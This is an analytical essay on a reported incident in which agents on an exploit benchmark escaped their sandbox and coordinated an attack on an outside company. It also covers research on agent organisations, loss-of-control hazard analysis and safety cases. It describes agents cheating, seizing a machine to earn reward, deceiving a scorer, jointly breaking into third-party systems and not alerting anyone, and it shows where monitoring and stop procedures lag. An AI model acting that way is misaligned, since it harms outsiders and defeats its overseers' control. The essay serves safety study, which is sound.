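About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that were active on the message board and had been there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

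OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed the surrounding computer systems during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a post, but the practice website offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

If the fault lies in the model, the remedy is to train it differently. OpenAI plans to penalise such behaviour more widely during training and to intervene in a run when misbehaviour becomes severe. It has also restricted access to the research model. In its public summary, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits the view that the model is at fault.

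The model's training can't explain why its conduct varies so much with its surroundings. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software from its products, and the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. But even a much smaller effect would mean that the conduct depended on both the model and its scaffold.

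### The attack as the effect of a task

Across all its internal tests, OpenAI has never seen a model produce a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share, 30 to 40 per cent, can't be done in the intended way. Both figures can be right if models sometimes reached a correct answer in a different way.

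Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. An agent with an impossible task, days to work on it and a score to earn will run out of legitimate things to try. The obvious remedies are to remove the impossible tasks, give credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done, and limit the time agents have. Telling agents how the scorer worked might also have helped, since they were trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

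OpenAI notes that it is hard to make sure every problem is solvable when it trains models on so many. But an impossible task doesn't force an agent to attack a third party. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no model has solved. Only about 1,200 used the message board. The others may not have found it, but an agent can also stop and report failure. These agents may have kept going because flawed tasks had already rewarded models for going out of bounds, as in the training exercise with the website. The task and the model's conduct are therefore not fully separate causes.

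### The attack as a failure of testing arrangements

Agents had been leaving one another messages through the shared service since May. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic took the service down, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

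Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which the same combination had already led to a serious breach of its systems in June.

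OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation and automatic monitoring of the reasoning agents write down as they work. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert also reached people, and they let the test continue, so a new rule may matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

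Weak isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, since most software would not look for login details even in a poorly isolated sandbox. Nearly all the evidence about the arrangements comes from OpenAI, because METR's terms excluded the company's safeguards and its response. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address the causes. The August investigation covered neither question, so the public has only OpenAI's answers.

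### Where a crowd of agents belongs

Selbst and colleagues' frames separate these explanations fairly well. In the algorithmic frame, ExploitGym is a list of tasks with a scoring rule, and an agent succeeds if it submits the right flag, no matter how it obtained it. A researcher has to move to the data frame to question the 198 tasks or count attacks on outsiders as failures. Only the sociotechnical frame includes the staff who let the test continue.

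None of the three frames obviously covers the agents as a group. The group was organised in ways that a reader could not see from any single transcript. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others followed shared rules for putting work on hold or vetoing it, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Yet the group contained no people. It also differs from an ordinary AI system with several models because the agents made the connections themselves, which OpenAI had meant to prevent.

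It seems better to treat the group of agents as a technical system larger than the model and smaller than the company, and to examine it separately. If the group counted as the social element that Selbst and colleagues require, a study of 1,200 agents could meet their minimum without including a single person, even though they introduced the requirement to bring people and institutions into the analysis.

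An invented example shows why testing one agent is not enough. Suppose a lone agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a working login. The chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds one is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If one agent obtains a login, the others can use it only if the agents exchange messages. On 11 July, after one agent on the message board confirmed a way in, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent.

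| Explanation | Whose output? | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct of a model | One agent's actions | The model's training | The tasks and the sandbox | Other agents; OpenAI's staff |
| Task and scoring | The agents' attempts at each task | The tasks, the scorer and the time allowed | The model | OpenAI's staff |
| Testing arrangements | OpenAI's conduct of the test | Isolation, monitoring and who may stop a test | The model's tendencies | How training produced those tendencies |
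| Group of agents | The agents' joint actions | Whether and how they communicate | Each agent's model and task | The people running the test |

### One agent compared with an organisation of agents

METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, so they can't show how much the group changed its members' behaviour. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of effect in a controlled setting by giving the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles that exchange messages and share a goal. Alignment here means following the published principles that Anthropic, where most of the authors work, uses to train its Claude models.

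Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. The researchers based them on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies for harming the public. The organisation worked like a consultancy, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing. A model then graded each proposal for business value and, on a scale from 1 to 7, for ethics. The other two tasks were to write software, one program to recommend news and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The news program could get more views by spreading false stories, and the sepsis program could cut costs by missing sick patients.

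With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals but 2.92 points lower on ethics. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a task about expanding a social media company, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

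People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the gap. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57), so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers tested five models but do not claim that every model would show the gap.

They attribute the gap partly to the division of labour, because an agent working on a small part of a problem tends to overlook the ethical limits on the whole. Refusals also had less effect in an organisation. When some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. Simply having agents review the work did not close the gap. A company that has tested one agent therefore still needs to test the team it plans to deploy.

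The experiment is better evidence than the July attack for Großmann's argument that alignment does not compose, because agents that knowingly break into a company are not individually aligned either. The researchers also built the organisations in their experiment and assigned the roles, whereas the agents in the July attack formed a group against OpenAI's intentions.

### Agents that knew and continued

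Agents losing track of their limits can't explain much of what happened in July. METR's transcripts contradict an article that month in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the researchers found none that concluded it was allowed. The researchers checked this point in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the agents' long efforts to deceive the scorer also suggest that they knew the attack wasn't allowed.

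A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to ask the owner of a private dataset for access by email, because it saw the email as unwanted contact or manipulation, though METR thinks this agent probably took part in the attack. These cases show that the model could recognise a limit and act on it, even when it had the same kind of task and the same message board as the other agents. An explanation based only on the task, the group or the company is therefore incomplete.

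The model's conduct doesn't fully explain the attack either. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its stated reasons were the impossibility of the task and the behavior of the other agents. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused an action, but these reasons are consistent with the figures on unsolved tasks and on how quickly agents joined.

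Better training alone would also have to work almost perfectly. If each agent stopped at the limit 99.9 per cent of the time, about 20 out of 20,000 would still go past it, and any of them could share what it found with the others.

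## Hazard analysis of a whole AI company

Even after excellent training, a few agents may go past a limit, so their developer must be able to stop them in time. The month before the attack on Hugging Face, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined what might prevent a developer from doing so. They considered a company that uses its own AI agents to write code and carry out research. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside the company soon enough to prevent serious harm.

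The researchers drew the boundary around the whole company, including its engineers, safety staff, monitoring software and internal rules as well as the model. The company is generic, reconstructed from regulations and from documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published. The researchers don't claim that any real developer works exactly this way.

### How the analysis works

Many older methods of safety engineering look for the part whose failure caused an accident. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the central method of the study, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

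1. *Losses and hazards.* The analysts list the outcomes that the people responsible for the system find unacceptable. This study has six, including loss of trade secrets, loss of revenue and loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were at their worst. One of the eight hazards here is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. Reversing a hazard gives a safety requirement, in this case that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capabilities.
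2. *Control structure.* They draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The diagram here has an oversight team, a software engineer and a coding agent, with the company's code at the bottom.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or not long enough. Seven instructions produced 22 unsafe actions.
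4. *Causal scenarios.* They work out how each unsafe action could come about. Someone might decide badly on correct information or receive wrong or late information. An instruction might also fail to get through, or have an unexpected effect.

### A stop order that comes too late

The oversight team's ability to shut down a running agent is normally a safeguard, but a shutdown becomes an unsafe control action if it comes only after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues highlight two ways this could happen. The team may see the need to act while the company's decision procedure takes too long, or the warning may wait in a queue before anyone on the team sees it. They also list a case in which automated systems have already passed the harmful output on, so shutting down the agent no longer helps.

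Published descriptions of monitoring give a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and review by a person. But agents may work for hours on one task. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour task, and monitoring begins when the task ends. A reviewer sees the change

7 hours + 30 minutes = 7.5 hours

after the agent made it, when there is no longer a running agent to stop. Reviewing twice as fast would save 15 minutes, whereas checking during the task could save seven hours. Developers do have some checks that work during a task, such as software that blocks risky actions, so not every harmful change would go unnoticed for this long.

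In this example, the monitor, the reviewer and the agent may all have worked as intended, and no test of the model would have revealed the delay. The study's remedy is to require that the company be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the agent can complete it. If it can't, it must slow the agent down or hold back its output.

The results depend on the analysts' judgement. The study's table links the late stop to three hazards, including the mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard that seems the closest match, which is that agents act faster than the oversight team can respond. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and a second instance of it to sort them into general types. They checked the scenarios but warn that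 using the model may have skewed which ones they considered.

### What the companion methods add

System-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) checks whether a plan assigns every control an owner and gives that owner the necessary information. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to the published safety policies. They found much about monitoring and code review, but nobody named as responsible for maintaining the policy on what models may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing a model in use, or reporting incidents to the regulator. California law already requires the risk assessments and incident reports.

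They also report that the policies name someone who may expand a model's use but nobody who may reduce it. This slightly overstates the problem, because their own table gives an executive safety officer the power to restrict deployment. The clearer gap is that the policies name nobody who can pause a model when confidence in it drops.

Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) to find how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard without any single failure. For example, a company may upgrade its model overnight while its monitoring is still set up for the old one. A code reviewer may read the agent's explanation first, then check whether the code fits it instead of judging the code independently. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions that are each reasonable but all weaken the controls.

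### What public documents could not show

The study identifies what outsiders cannot verify, which is useful to a regulator, but it can't show that any of these hazards exists at a real company, because someone may do a task even if the policy names nobody for it. Relying on documents limits FRAM most, because it requires observing how people actually work, and the documents describe only how they are supposed to work. The researchers declined to rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each one arises. After the June alert, OpenAI staff let a test continue, which suggests that late decisions do happen, but one case can't show how common they are.

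Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to give auditors figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of exceptions to the rules, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Only summaries would be public, because the details could help an attacker.

Even with a boundary around the whole company, the analysis doesn't count harm to outsiders, because all six losses are losses to the developer. If the developer's agents broke into another company, the analysis would record damage to the developer's reputation, legal standing or ethical standards, but not the harm to the victim. The researchers chose this limit because they thought that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse. But an analyst can list harm to outsiders as a loss without modeling the outsiders themselves.

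### What a safety case assures

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts one for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The agent might put harmful code into them, either by mistake or by scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. RobotCorp's safety requirements cover injuries to its own employees and to its customers' employees, whom it does not control.

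Barrett and colleagues hold that a safety case should state what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. For RobotCorp, the answers are roughly these:

- *Assured:* the agent as RobotCorp has set it up, with its scaffold and permissions; the controls that monitor its code and its activity on other company systems; and changes to the robots that limit the damage if harmful code gets through.
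- *Relied on but not assured:* Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate departments, the law, and the person who makes the decision.
- *Out of scope:* risks from code written by people, which an earlier safety case covers, and use of the agent outside product development. The claim also lasts only three months, and a new version of Gemini would need fresh validation before it could add code.

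The list shows what would undermine the case. For instance, if Google changed the model, RobotCorp could no longer rely on the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues first hoped to reuse a 2025 safety case in which Google DeepMind researchers argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. But the team found that the argument depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get when it buys the model. The DeepMind researchers also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in harm, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Because the safety claim covered the developer's staff as well as the model, applying it to RobotCorp would have been an example of the portability trap.

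The team could not make a convincing case for its original plan, and a case became feasible only after two changes. First, the team widened the system to include RobotCorp's software development, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings, which gave it more places to catch harmful code. Second, it replaced the decision to deploy the agent with a less critical decision about whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The trial is a good example of how to state a boundary, but it doesn't show that the agent would be safe, because there is no evidence yet for the new controls and nobody has justified the target of a 1 in 10,000 risk.

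### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes *upstream* safety work, which examines a general-purpose model apart from any particular application, from *downstream* work, which examines a product where people use it. Upstream work might test, for example, whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. Downstream work has to consider the setting, because the same humanoid robot needs different precautions in different places. It must limit the force it uses on frail residents in a care home, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

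Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will go, and a standard for car electronics explicitly allows this. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and a car might have one, two or three motors, so somebody has to analyse every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

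In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI developers and alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case. In their view, most "alignment safety cases" are made at release and rely on tests having found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A safety case should likewise run from the system's design to its retirement. It should also cover the organisation that builds the system, which they think matters more as systems become more capable.

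They sketch such an argument for two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to be aligned. For each, they ask for evidence from development, release and the period after release. But nearly all the evidence they list concerns technical measures or users' access, and the results are placeholders such as "X%". The sketch extends the system's boundary in time, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, but it hardly includes the managers who decide whether to act on a bad result.

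The contrast with traditional engineering is also less sharp than this critique suggests. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the critique, write that traditional practice also treated deployment as the critical decision and examined later updates less closely. AI developers who frequently update a model would need to improve on that practice.

### Does safety exist only for the whole?

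*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes the case for a wide boundary furthest. Its title combines AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a model tells two categories apart, with a reference to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. Car makers at the time promoted "engineering, education and enforcement", but by engineering they meant the design of roads, which left the car outside the frame. Kroll and colleagues think AI developers also draw the frame too narrowly when they equate good benchmark results with safety.

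They argue that safety exists only for the "composed assemblage" of technology, people and organisations in their economic and cultural setting. They call claims that components are safe "merely technical artifice" when there is no context of use. In this report's terms, safety is an end-to-end property of the sociotechnical frame, much as Selbst and colleagues say of fairness.

One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A component can also do harm by working well, as when a more accurate classifier makes abusive surveillance more effective. These examples are good evidence that a safe component does not guarantee a safe system, but they don't show that claims about components are irrelevant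 to safety.

### Where the assemblage ends

Kroll and colleagues admit that it is often hard to say exactly where a system ends. Their definition of an AI system includes political and economic forces, whereas Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary at the edge of the company, and Barrett and colleagues treat the law as part of the system's environment. If safety is a property only of the whole system, nobody can test a claim that a system is safe without knowing where it ends.

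Kroll and colleagues partly answer this by treating a safety claim as relative to its assumptions and its model of the system. They also accept that an analysis is valid only within its own frame, and warn that a very detailed one may lead people to think the real system is safe. But if a safety claim about a company can hold under stated assumptions, a safety claim about a component can too.

STPA's practical rule is to draw the system boundary where the responsible people's control ends. This works well for choosing remedies, since RobotCorp can change its code reviews but not the law. It works poorly for deciding whose injuries count, because the people most at risk may have no control over the system. Analysts should decide this separately, as RobotCorp's team did when it counted injuries to its customers' employees.

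The table applies the four questions to the analyses in this section.

| Analysis | Whose output? | Open to question or change | Held fixed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis of a generic developer | The company's control of its agents | Permissions, monitoring, procedures and responsibilities | The safeguards as the public documents describe them | Harm to outsiders, except as a loss to the company; how often hazards arise |
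| RobotCorp's safety case | Robots running code that the agent helped write | The agent's setup, the controls, the robots and the decision itself | Gemini 2.5 as supplied, the law and the decision-maker | Risks from human-written code; other uses and model versions |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | The model's actions inside Google | Whether the model has the abilities it would need to scheme | Google's oversight | Customers, and harms below the "severe" level |
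| Alignment safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues describe them | A system at release | The tests and the safeguards | Earlier decisions about design and training | Most of the organisation and the system's later life |

### Facts about the model

A wide analysis also depends on knowledge of the model. One hazard in the June study is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. Information about staff and procedures cannot establish whether they match, so someone has to test the model.

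Suppose agents make 100,000 changes to a company's code each month, one change in 10,000 is harmful, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful change gets through each month. If the company switches to a model that makes ten times as many harmful changes, ten get through. If it keeps the old model but overworked reviewers catch only half of the harmful changes, five get through.

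Old model, good review: 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1

New model, good review: 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 10

Old model, poor review: 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 5

An auditor who studied only the organisation would miss the difference between one and ten, and an auditor who tested only the model would miss the difference between one and five. In practice the organisation and the model can also affect each other, since a new model may make mistakes that reviewers find harder to spot.

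Kroll and colleagues accept that good component properties are necessary for responsible design, though not sufficient for safety. That position is more defensible than calling those properties artifice, and it allows for component claims that hold under stated conditions. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply such claims with their models, as parts makers do in other safety-critical industries. A developer would specify the conditions for each claim, list the model's known failure modes, and publish test results for an identified version. RobotCorp could then design its controls around the version it had bought, but it would still have to show that its staff and robots met the developer's conditions.
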